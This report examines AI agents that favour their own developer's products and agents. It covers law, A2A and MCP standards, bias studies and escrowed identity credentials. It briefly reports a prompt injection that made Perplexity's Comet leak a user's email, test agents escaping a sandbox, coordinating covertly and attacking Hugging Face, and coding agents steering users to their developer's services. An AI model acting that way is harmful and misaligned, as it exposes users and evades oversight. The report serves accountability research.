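The platform operator has the best access and the most serious conflict of interest. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) cites Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. An auditor that the platform must admit, but doesn't pay or choose, would have good access and more independence.

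Regulators have the strongest powers, but current rules fit this problem badly. US lending law forbids discrimination by traits such as race and sex, but not by the model behind a customer's agent. A draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and forbid agents to benefit at their own users' expense. Genasci Smith and colleagues go further and propose a legal duty of loyalty to the user. In the lending case, however, the agent's user is the lender, so the agent could be loyal to its user and still mistreat the rejected customer.

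The FTC can already act against unfair practices in commerce, and this power might cover such a customer. Its guidelines require people who endorse a product to disclose any connection that could affect their credibility, a rule that could apply to an agent that steers business to its developer. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it is unclear how the FTC will use either power against agents.

### Competition law cuts both ways

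Competition law already limits some favouritism by powerful companies. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act now bans this practice, but only for large platforms the Commission has designated. In the United States, a case against one company acting alone generally requires proof that it has monopoly power or is close to getting it.

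These rules fit a dominant developer whose agents steer customers to its own products. They fit the lender's case much less well. The lender gains nothing from its agent's favouritism, and Anthropic, which might gain, didn't make the loan decision.

The same body of law also restricts how developers could punish one another. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed that their agents would refuse to deal with any developer whose agents failed an audit, this would be a boycott organised by competitors, however good the motive. A guild of American dress designers organised a similar boycott in the 1930s to stop shops from selling copies of its members' designs. The guild inspected shops, held hearings, and had its members refuse to supply offenders. The US Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941, holding that the boycott wasn't justified even if the copying was unlawful.

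US courts have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of an industry body's rules against the harm to competition, so common sanctions aren't necessarily illegal. The legal risk is lower if an independent auditor tests every developer against published criteria, offers an appeal and publishes the results, and each platform or operator then decides for itself how to respond. Developers would still have to be careful about what they shared, because records detailed enough to reveal favouritism could also reveal their prices and customers to competitors.

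## What can interoperability standards do against favouritism?

Interoperability standards help agents from different developers work together, but they don't stop an agent from treating outsiders worse. They can make favouritism easier by giving origin a standard field in an agent's public description. The two main standards are Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 for communication between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data.

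### What a common protocol covers

Without a common protocol, engineers must write custom code for every pair of systems that work together, a problem that Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives as the reason for A2A. The number of pairs grows quickly:

connections needed for n systems = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Twelve systems need 66 custom connections, whereas with a common protocol each system needs to implement only the protocol.

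Suppose a customer's agent runs on GPT and asks a lender's agent, which runs on Claude, for a lower interest rate. Under the A2A specification, the exchange could go like this:

1. **Discovery.** The customer's agent fetches the lender's agent card, a short file at a standard address on the lender's website.
2. **Description.** The card lists what the lender's agent can do, which formats it accepts and how to log in.
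3. **Authentication.** The customer authorises the agent through the lender's login system, and the agent attaches the resulting credential to its requests.
4. **Request.** The customer's agent sends a message asking for the lower rate. The lender's agent opens a numbered task.
5. **Tool use.** The lender's agent looks up the customer's repayment history in a database. This step can use MCP.
6. **Further information.** The lender's agent marks the task as needing input and asks for proof of income. The customer's agent sends a payslip under the same task number.
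7. **Result.** The lender's agent marks the task as completed and attaches an offer, or marks it as rejected.

A2A doesn't handle payment. If the customer owed a fee, the agents could use the Agent Payments Protocol, an extension by Google Cloud and PayPal that authorises payments between agents.

These steps don't require the two agents to have the same developer, and A2A already connects products from different companies. For example, Huawei's phone assistant uses it to start messages and calls in Tencent's WeChat.

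### Where an agent's origin appears

The table lists the fields that could reveal an agent's origin. The A2A entries follow the specification and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a copy of the specification's data model.

| Field | Required? | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A2A card: name, description and skills | Yes | Anyone who reads the card, before making contact |
| A2A card: provider (an organisation and its web address) | No | The same readers, if the operator fills it in |
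| A2A message: additional data | No | The other agent, if the sender includes any |
| MCP request: client's name and version | Recommended | Whoever runs the tool, with every request |
| MCP result: server's name and version | Recommended | The client, with every result |

None of these fields is meant to name the underlying model. The closest is A2A's provider field, which the specification defines loosely as the agent's service provider. The specification's example is Google, a model developer, but operators can list themselves instead. For example, the card for The Website Specification, a site with its own question-answering agent, lists the site's owner. The field can therefore mislead an agent that treats it as an origin label. It can also be left out, as it is from the shortened card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*.

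Hiding the provider field would achieve little if an operator revealed the model in a required field, for instance by naming its agent "Claude loan assistant".

In the lending example, the card describes the lender's agent, because that agent receives the requests. The customer's agent can send requests without a card, and its messages have no standard field for its developer. So A2A doesn't by itself give the lender's agent the information it would need to discriminate by developer, although the text of a message or the login credential might. But a customer's agent can read the card's provider field and avoid lenders whose agents come from a rival developer.

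MCP exposes the client instead. In the July 2026 version, each request carries the client's identity, whereas earlier versions exchanged it once, when a connection opened (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The list of changes recommends that clients identify themselves but doesn't require it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The identity is an application's name, such as "my-app". If the application is a developer's own product, its name also reveals the developer, and a rival that runs a tool the application uses could give it slower or worse service.

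### Cheaper dealings, visible labels

A standard removes one sound reason for an agent to prefer its own developer's services, which is the cost of connecting to others. Suppose an agent needs a document translated. Its developer's service charges $10, and an outside service charges $8 but costs another $3 to connect to. The agent is right to choose its developer's service. If a standard cuts the connection cost to 50 cents, the outside service becomes cheaper by $1.50. But if the agent treats its developer's name as worth an extra $2, it still chooses its developer's service, and its operator pays $1.50 more than necessary. The standard at least makes the bias easier to detect, because connection costs no longer explain the choice.

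A provider field also lets agents identify each other's origin with almost no effort. This removes the small effort of telling groups apart, which helped even-handed agents in Kaznatcheev's simulations.

Standards could also increase the harm from separate reputation records. They would probably lead agents to deal with more outsiders, and in Nakamura and Masuda's model, halving the share of dealings within a group doubles the favouritism gap under the lenient rule. Outsiders may still be better off, because they get business they would otherwise miss. But a common protocol would work better if agents also shared a single reputation record.

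### Agents that choose their developer's products

Once agents can connect to any service, much depends on which one they choose. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models that write code choose services from companies tied to their own developers. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, in which several companies offer comparable services. Ten of the 13 models had ties to one of these companies. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had none and served as controls:

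bias = share of a model's code using its affiliated company's services − share of the controls' code using them

Comparing a model's choices with those of the controls accounts for a service's general popularity. In one messaging scenario, every model used Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's. Gemini's use of Google's service here is not evidence of bias, because the controls used it too.

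The researchers collected 15,600 pieces of code that models wrote in a single step. They also had ten of the models work as agents, building 2,000 small projects of ten files each. These three models had the largest biases:

| Model | Company whose services counted as its own | Bias in single-step code | Bias as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
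| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

Six of the ten affiliated models showed a significant bias in single-step code, and all seven tested as agents favoured their own side. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned away from Google in single-step code but favoured it by 16.3 points as an agent. Tests of isolated answers may therefore miss a bias that appears in longer work.

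Models also tended to repeat their early choices. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files whose tasks didn't depend on that decision. This doesn't show how much the first choice mattered, because a model that generally chooses Google would often use it later anyway. Either way, the user's project becomes harder to move to another company.

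The controls don't rule out every other explanation. For instance, a model's training may cover its developer's services better, so it may write more reliable code for them. The study measured what the models chose but not why, and those models are now several releases old.

Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found that the software around a model can matter more than the model. It tested two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. In 750 runs, the agents added an AI feature to a program that didn't yet use any AI company's software. When free to choose a toolkit, Claude Code used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. In another 1,200 runs, the agents designed systems for tasks such as settling contract disputes and chose which models would act as judges. When they weren't given a list of options,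 both nearly always chose their own model.

The researchers then told each agent that its rival was the better option. Codex mostly switched, while Claude Code didn't. But when they ran the same Claude model directly, without Claude Code, it behaved very differently:

| Choice after a recommendation of the rival | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | The same model run directly |
|---|---|---|
| Used Anthropic's toolkit | 88% | 16% |
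| Appointed Claude as judge | 92% | 7% |

Claude Code comes with standing instructions and a list of "skills", one of which covers building with Anthropic's toolkit. In one run, Claude cited that skill in its reasoning as grounds for ignoring the recommendation. No similar reasoning appeared in the judging runs. The comparison shows that the surrounding software caused most of the preference, but not which part of it. The rival's advantages were also invented, so refusing to switch isn't always a mistake, although Claude did switch when run directly.

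Not all coding agents recommend their own developer first. Amplifying asked several agents which company's model to build on. Claude Code recommended Anthropic every time, while two Chinese agents, Kimi Code and ZCode, never put their own developers first when asked in English.

Free Systems found no meaningful favouritism when the agents reviewed code labelled as Claude's, Codex's or a human's. This seems to conflict with the grading experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which Claude Code favoured answers attributed to Claude. The tasks may explain the difference. Betley and colleagues made agents pick the best of four answers, and a slight preference can decide between answers of similar quality without noticeably changing a score.

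Advice can favour a developer in subtler ways. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how workers can reshape a dull job in 50% of answers when Anthropic made the offer, and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

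### Which of these a standard could correct

A standard is most useful when a label causes the bias and the agent doesn't need the label to do its work. When Betley and colleagues told the graders to load only the columns containing questions and answers, the bias disappeared in both Claude Code and Codex. A vaguer instruction, to load whatever columns a fair assessment required, worked only for Claude Code. This suggests that software should remove the label before the agent sees it, instead of leaving the agent to decide what is fair.

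A2A makes the provider field fairly easy to remove, because software can delete a field in a known place far more reliably than a name in a paragraph. If the operator has signed the card to show that nobody has altered it, the software would have to check the signature before deleting the field, since the signature covers the whole card.

Standards can do less about the choice of services. A catalogue could list every compatible service, but Catal and colleagues found that listing the alternatives had mixed effects. It cut the bias of Amazon's Nova Pro as an agent from 51 points to about 11, while the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13 to 20. A common interface would help more with the consequences of a bad choice, because a user could replace the service without rewriting the whole project.

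Neither A2A nor MCP would correct the preference that Claude Code's software introduced. A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. This protects trade secrets and makes the standard easier to adopt, but it also means the standard doesn't cover the instructions that shape an agent's choices. A message format also can't correct slanted career advice, because every paper the agent cites may be real and relevant.

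### Who runs the standards

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025 with founding projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). MCP was one of those projects, and A2A joined in August 2026. The foundation's members pay for different tiers. In February 2026 it announced 18 new Gold members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, and 79 new Silver members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Another 43 members, including government organisations, had joined by May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026).

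Linux Foundation projects of this kind typically give board seats to the members that pay the most, let smaller members elect a few representatives, and leave technical decisions to each project's maintainers. If the Agentic AI Foundation follows that pattern, no single developer could rewrite A2A to suit itself, but the largest developers would have more say than a small lender or its customers. That matters for decisions such as whether to make the provider field compulsory, because a developer with a popular name would gain from displaying it.

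Official bodies are at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts a May 2026 draft for a shared agent directory (IETF, 2026) and a July draft on how agents find tools and one another (*AI Agent Discovery*, IETF, 2026). Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and the IETF doesn't endorse. They deal mainly with finding agents, and a directory doesn't establish which model each agent runs on.

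### Do open standards produce equal treatment?

Supporters expect open standards to make developers' agents more interchangeable. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that housing A2A and MCP together could let businesses choose AI providers on cost, performance and speed. The standards make this possible, but whether agents choose on those criteria depends on at least three further conditions.

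**Neutral ranking.** API Evangelist (2026) describes a catalogue of agent cards that users can search by skill, tag or provider. An agent that searches by provider can exclude all other providers' agents before contacting any, which leaves no refusals for an auditor to count. Ranking can also exclude agents, for example if an agent contacts only the first three of twenty lenders. The Website Specification's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft standard meant to help agents decide which service to use as well as where to find it, so the choice of ranking criteria will matter. An auditor could run a label-swap test, changing only a card's provider field to see whether its ranking changes.

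API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an agent card, but a client that follows the standard can read the cards of only ten. Developers may write workarounds for the faults they meet most often, which are probably in their own customers' cards. Their agents would then work better with their customers' agents than with others, even though nobody intended it. The A2A project now has a conformance testing kit, and a catalogue could require agents to pass such a test before it lists them.

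Agents can comply with the A2A protocol and still shut out other developers' agents. A2A lets each operator decide whose credentials to accept. An operator can also make an optional extension of the protocol compulsory for its own agent, which must then return an error to any client that doesn't support the extension. If a developer kept the details of such an extension to itself, only its own agents could connect. Publishing the extension and licensing it to everyone on the same terms would prevent this.

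Even if all three conditions hold, a compliant agent can still discriminate. A2A has a "rejected" state for tasks that an agent decides not to perform, and the agent doesn't have to give a reason. A lender's agent could reject every customer whose agent appears to run on GPT and still pass every conformance test. It could also keep asking those customers for more documents until they give up, since each request would be valid under the protocol.

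Common task states let auditors count rejections and requests for more information the same way on every platform. Auditors can then swap origin labels to test whether origin explains the differences. Requiring agents to give reasons for their decisions would help little, because they rarely acknowledge the influence of origin.

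## Who should be able to learn an agent's origin?

An agent's user and operator, and sometimes an investigator, need to know which developer trained its model. The agents it deals with almost never need this information, and an origin label can lead them to favour agents from their own developer. It is therefore best to hide origin from other agents but keep it available to the people who need it.

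*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recommends that agents working in one group see only what each of them can do, while the program that coordinates them keeps the developers' names for debugging and accountability. When agents belong to different companies, no single program coordinates them all, so someone else has to hold the names and decide who may see them.

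### Reasons to disclose

Someone harmed by an agent must be able to find whoever is responsible. That is usually the operator, which chose the agent's instructions and tools. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that agents currently present their users' own credentials, so a bank sees only the user. The bank can't refuse requests that go beyond what the user authorised, and a court has no record linking a harmful act to the company that deployed the agent. To start a complaint, the victim needs only a persistent ID for the agent and an authority that can match it to an operator. The developer matters if the investigation suggests the model was at fault.

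Withdrawing a faulty model version requires more detail, because whoever does it needs to know the developer, the exact version and which agents run on it. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to aircraft IDs, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and also give access to information about all 747s. Other agents only need to know that a credential is no longer valid, but even that can reveal origin. If a quarter of the agents in a market lose their credentials an hour after OpenAI announces a fault, others can guess which model those agents use.

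Sometimes the fault is in the product around the model. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI assistant. A user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page led the assistant to give an attacker the user's email. To respond to such a flaw, a shop's security team would need the product's name and version, not just the name of the underlying model.

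Disclosure can also expose failures or collusion among one developer's agents. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Credentials wouldn't stop an attacker, which could refuse to show them, but they could reveal joint behaviour among agents that trade openly. Suppose four models are equally common, and ten agents that stop bidding in an auction at the same moment all run on the same model. If the choice of model made no difference to when agents stopped, all ten would share a model only about four times in a million.

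The ten agents might be colluding, or they might be copies of one model that reached the same conclusion separately. A market monitor can spot the pattern using codes such as "developer 3", without learning the developers' names. The agents mustn't see the codes, because colours alone were enough to split the groups in the voting games.

Some organisations must also obey legal limits on suppliers. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, in banks, government agencies and state-owned enterprises. A bank under such a rule has to know what its own agent runs on. If a rule also covered outside agents, compliance staff would need to know only whether any of an agent's suppliers were on the restricted list. Checking only the model's developer would miss OpenClaw, which is software built around a model.

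Finally, people choosing an agent should know who trained its model, who operates it and which companies pay either of them, because some agents steer users towards their developers' services. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure solves this problem, since it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to. The other party to a deal may also have a reason to ask. For example, a borrower who doesn't want a particular company to process their payslips needs to know whose model the lender's agent uses. The lender can tell the borrower directly and leave this information out of the data the borrower's agent reads.

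The table shows what each audience needs.

| Audience | Developer or model version | Operator | Persistent handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent in a deal | No | Only if the deal depends on it | Yes |
| The person or firm behind that agent | If it must avoid a supplier or cares who processes its data | Usually | Yes |
| The agent's own user | Yes | Yes | No |
| A platform's security team | If a known flaw affects it, along with the product version | Yes | Yes |
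| An auditor or market monitor | A code for each developer | A code for each operator | Yes |
| Whoever withdraws a faulty version | Yes | Yes, to notify it | Yes |
| An investigator or court | If the model may be at fault | Yes | Yes |

### "This is an AI" and "this is Claude"

Current disclosure laws mostly require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but not which one. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The statement "I am an automated assistant" would be enough. The duty applies only to disclosure to people, so it doesn't require a customer's agent to tell a lender's agent anything. A California law in force since 2019 similarly forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial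 identity in order to make a sale.

Two other duties in the EU Act require disclosure of names or technical details, but neither requires an agent to tell another agent who developed it. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, must put its name and contact address on the system or its documents. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them.

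The AI AGENT Act, a US bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would go further. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would require any provider that operates or offers an agent to register with the FTC before the agent uses a large platform's interface, whether or not the provider trained the model. Platforms could turn away agents whose providers hadn't registered, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

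In return, platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to let agents act for their users on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The draft would thus let platforms see who provides an agent but limit what they can do with that information. This might work for a few large platforms that the FTC can watch, but most lenders are too small for the rule to cover.

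### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

The company that demands identification may also compete with the agent, as in the dispute over Perplexity's Comet. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser in each request, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity declined, and Amazon, which has its own shopping agents, sued in November 2025.

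In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store, but a federal appeals court lifted the order in August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the reasoning. US anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals court treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user was accessing Amazon, because the user's own browser sent every request. Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September.

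The ruling doesn't settle who is responsible for what such an agent does. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions back. Educated Guesswork argues that where the model runs matters little, because Perplexity could run it on the user's computer and still control it through software updates. Tracing harm therefore requires a record of who controls an agent as well as whose computer it uses.

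Later in September, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law and that Amazon objects, among other things, to Muse not identifying itself. Websites can ask automated visitors to stay away by listing their names in a file called robots.txt. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that the file couldn't single out Muse because Muse gave no name. Amazon was still able to recognise Muse and block it.

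Amazon has legitimate security reasons to want agents identified, but identification also makes them easier to exclude. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents* reports that Amazon had already changed its site's code to keep out agents from Google, Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Voluntary labels will probably become as unreliable as browser names if agents get worse treatment for identifying themselves honestly. Educated Guesswork describes how sites turned off features for browsers whose names they didn't recognise, so browser makers began to imitate the names of popular rivals. The user-agent string that Chrome sends to identify itself still contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi, a smaller browser, mostly sends Chrome's string.

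### How an escrowed identity works

An escrowed identity avoids the choice between naming an agent to everyone and naming it to no one. A trusted party holds the agent's origin and reveals it only under conditions set in advance. It works in five steps:

1. **Checking.** An issuer verifies the operator's legal identity and asks the company that hosts the model to confirm which model the agent uses.
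2. **Issuing.** The issuer gives the agent a credential, a digitally signed file that lists the developer, the operator, what the agent may do and when the credential expires.
3. **Dealing.** The agent trades under a lasting pseudonym, such as "agent 7316". Other agents look up that name in the shared registry and add to its record.
4. **Proving.** The agent proves whatever facts a deal requires, such as its authority to renegotiate a loan, and keeps the rest hidden.
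5. **Revealing.** If someone presents good evidence of harm, a separate authority reveals the operator and, if necessary, the developer.

Selective disclosure means proving one fact without revealing the others. In a common method, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, converts the result into a short code and signs the list of codes. To prove its authority over a loan, the agent shows that fact and its random number. The lender's software recomputes the code and checks that it is on the signed list. The random numbers stop anyone from guessing the facts behind the other codes.

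The issuer's name on a credential can reveal an agent's origin. If Anthropic signed the credentials of every Claude agent, a lender could identify those agents by the signature. One solution is a single issuer for all developers. Another is a group signature, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed in 1991. Their example was an office printer reserved for one department. Users should be able to prove that they belong to the department without revealing their names, but if someone prints far too much, the director should be able to find out who it was.

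In many modern versions, each signature contains the signer's name, encrypted so that only the revealing authority can read it, and a proof that the name is genuine. If a group of developers signed credentials this way, a lender would know that one of the approved developers had vouched for an agent, but not which one.

Group signatures normally also prevent anyone from telling whether two signatures came from the same member. A reputation record depends on making that link, so the scheme adds a lasting pseudonym. Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer short-lived credentials limited to one task over persistent identities. An agent can have both if each short-lived credential carries the same pseudonym.

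The issuer's checks also make Sybil attacks harder, and they allow the issuer to give the registry the verified developer codes needed to correct for biased raters.

### A disputed loan

Suppose a budgeting company operates agents that run on GPT and negotiate for its customers. One of them, agent 7316, asks a lender's Claude agent to lower the interest rate on a customer's loan from 14% to 11%. Agent 7316 proves that its credential is valid and that the customer has authorised it, until Friday, to renegotiate the loan. The lender has to know the customer's name, but it doesn't learn which company operates agent 7316 or which model the agent runs on.

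The lender's agent looks up 7316 and finds 212 past deals and three upheld complaints. It asks for proof of income, receives a payslip showing $5,200 a month and agrees to 11%. Two months later, the customer's employer tells the lender that the real figure was $4,200. The customer says the original payslip was correct.

The lender sends the revealing authority the signed messages, the payslip and the employer's statement. The authority decides that this evidence is enough to identify the operator, and names the budgeting company to an investigator. The company's logs show that the customer uploaded the correct payslip and that the agent changed the figure without being instructed to.

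Now the model itself is under suspicion, so the authority also reveals the developer and version to the investigator. Nine of the 11 recent complaints about altered documents involve agents on this version. Because the version runs a fifth of the agents in the market, chance alone would produce about two. The investigator alerts OpenAI, and the issuer suspends credentials for agents on that version until OpenAI fixes it.

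The lender can recover its loss from the budgeting company without its own agent learning that 7316 ran on GPT. If the agent had learned this and saved it in memory, it might have become suspicious of every GPT agent, including those on sound versions.

The credential doesn't prove that GPT wrote any particular message, because the budgeting company could pass the check with GPT and later switch to a cheaper model. The host would have to confirm the model at each renewal, or sign each reply, to catch this.

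### What existing proposals put in an ID

Proposals for agent IDs are mostly meant to improve accountability, and several would let others see which model an agent uses. Reid and colleagues say their controls for multi-agent systems depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including agent identity standards.

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an agent an ID and making information about the underlying system available to anyone who interacts with that instance. They consider this most useful where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Users could use the ID to check safety certificates, and investigators could use it to find out whom to contact. But if the information named the model, the ID would also reveal the agent's origin.

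Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a decentralised identity, which an agent controls through its own cryptographic key, with no central office to assign names. It has four layers:

- a fingerprint computed from the model
- a behavioural fingerprint based on the agent's performance over time
- a cryptographic identity
- a delegation that ties the agent's actions to a responsible person for a limited period

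The behavioural fingerprint is meant to catch an operator that registers one model and secretly runs another. Ramil and colleagues argue that a rival scheme by Huang and colleagues would miss this because it stores the model's fingerprint as a description that an outside issuer vouches for. An attacker who took over the issuer could vouch for the wrong model. SPIFFE, a standard companies use to identify software on their servers, shows which program is running but not which model.

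But a behavioural fingerprint also lets others recognise a model, so publishing it would undo the effect of hiding the label. Only the developer or host can compute the model fingerprint of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so outsiders would still have to trust whoever computed it. Both fingerprints fit better in the sealed part of an escrowed identity, where only the issuer and investigators can see them.

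| Proposal | What it identifies | Does the other party learn the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One instance, with information about its system | Yes, if that information names the model |
| Ramil and colleagues | Model, behaviour, key and responsible person | Yes, unless the agent withholds the model fingerprint |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | User, deploying company and limits of authority | Not necessarily |
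| Escrowed identity | A pseudonym, with origin and operator sealed | No |

Genasci Smith and colleagues come closest to covering what a lender needs to know before a deal. They also point out that Warner's draft directs NIST, the US standards agency, to develop methods for verifying agents but doesn't require providers to use them. They suggest making use of these methods a condition of registration with the FTC.

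### Revealing origin after the terms are fixed

A lender could also learn the origin of a customer's agent after committing to loan terms. The lender's agent would make a signed offer that stayed open for, say, 24 hours. The customer's agent would reveal its developer only after receiving the offer, and the lender could then withdraw only for reasons listed in advance, such as a legal ban on that developer.

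Then the label could not affect the offer itself, and withdrawal rates could be compared by developer. If the lender withdrew 2% of its offers to Claude agents and 9% of those to GPT agents, an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

But late disclosure protects only the first deal between two agents, because with lasting pseudonyms a lender's agent can remember an origin once it learns it. Suppose 40% of requests come from agents it has dealt with before, and it favours Claude agents by 20 points whenever it knows their origin. The average gap is then 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, and it grows as more customers return. The lender's agent could also treat a GPT customer worse after the deal, for example by answering questions slowly. The lender's compliance staff should therefore receive the origin information and keep it out of the agent's memory.

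Late disclosure is most useful for large, one-off transactions where the buyer eventually has to know the supplier. In most other cases, a yes-or-no proof before the deal reveals less.

### Where the scheme could fail

Because there are only a few major developers, an agent can often guess another's origin, and each fact the other agent proves narrows the possibilities. Suppose five developers are equally common, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If the law bars one of them, proof that an agent's developer is allowed raises this to 25%. If only two of the other four store data in Europe, proof that the agent's data stays there raises it to 50%. Writing style can reveal more. Platforms should therefore limit which facts agents may demand, and an issuer could refuse to certify any fact that fewer than three developers share.

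The party that holds agents' identities may itself be a developer. Microsoft, for example, sells both AI agents and a service that manages agents' identities. Such a developer could learn which operators use its rivals' models and offer them discounts to switch. The risk is smaller if the issuer knows each agent's origin, the registry knows its deals, and neither knows both. The issuer should also be independent of every developer, though it may still be reluctant to offend the largest ones if they pay its fees.

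An authority with the power to reveal identities could misuse it, for example under pressure from a government or a large company. Cryptographers can split the key so that several independent parties must cooperate to reveal an identity. The table is based on an assumed 10% chance that each party gives in to an improper request and a 5% chance that it is unavailable for a proper one.

| Who must agree | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
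|---|---|---|
| One party | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three parties is better on both counts than trusting one. These figures assume that the parties act independently. The parties should be in different countries, because they would not be independent if one government could compel all three.

The authority also needs a standard of evidence. Courts in some US states have one for people who want to identify an anonymous online critic. In a 2001 New Jersey case, *Dendrite v. Doe*, the court required a company to notify the critic, quote the exact statements and produce evidence for its claim before it could learn the critic's name. A similar rule for agents would stop a company from using a vague complaint to find out who operates a rival agent.

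Operators may also try to evade the escrow. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls and left copies of the keys with two agencies. A year later, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that investigators needed to find the right key. The proof in a group signature prevents this kind of forgery, because recipients can reject any message whose hidden name doesn't pass the check. The proof doesn't stop an operator from lending its key to someone else, so the operator should remain liable for whatever anyone signs with it.

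Hiding origin also removes some useful evidence. Little is lost in predicting whether another agent will make the same decision, since sharing a developer is a weak sign of that. More can be lost in judging how reliable an agent is. Suppose agents on model X misstate income in 2% of loan applications and agents on model Y in 4%, and each misstatement costs the lender $1,000. A lender that knew the model would add $20 to the price of a loan for borrowers using X and $40 for those using Y. If the two models are equally common and the lender can't tell them apart, it adds $30 for everyone, so borrowers using X pay $10 too much.

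An agent's record of past deals makes up for much of this loss once it is long enough, but new agents have no record. The issuer could instead certify that a new agent had passed an independent accuracy test, without naming its model. But if only X's agents passed, the certificate would reveal the developer as clearly as a label. A lender can't use all the evidence about a model's reliability without also learning something about which model it is.
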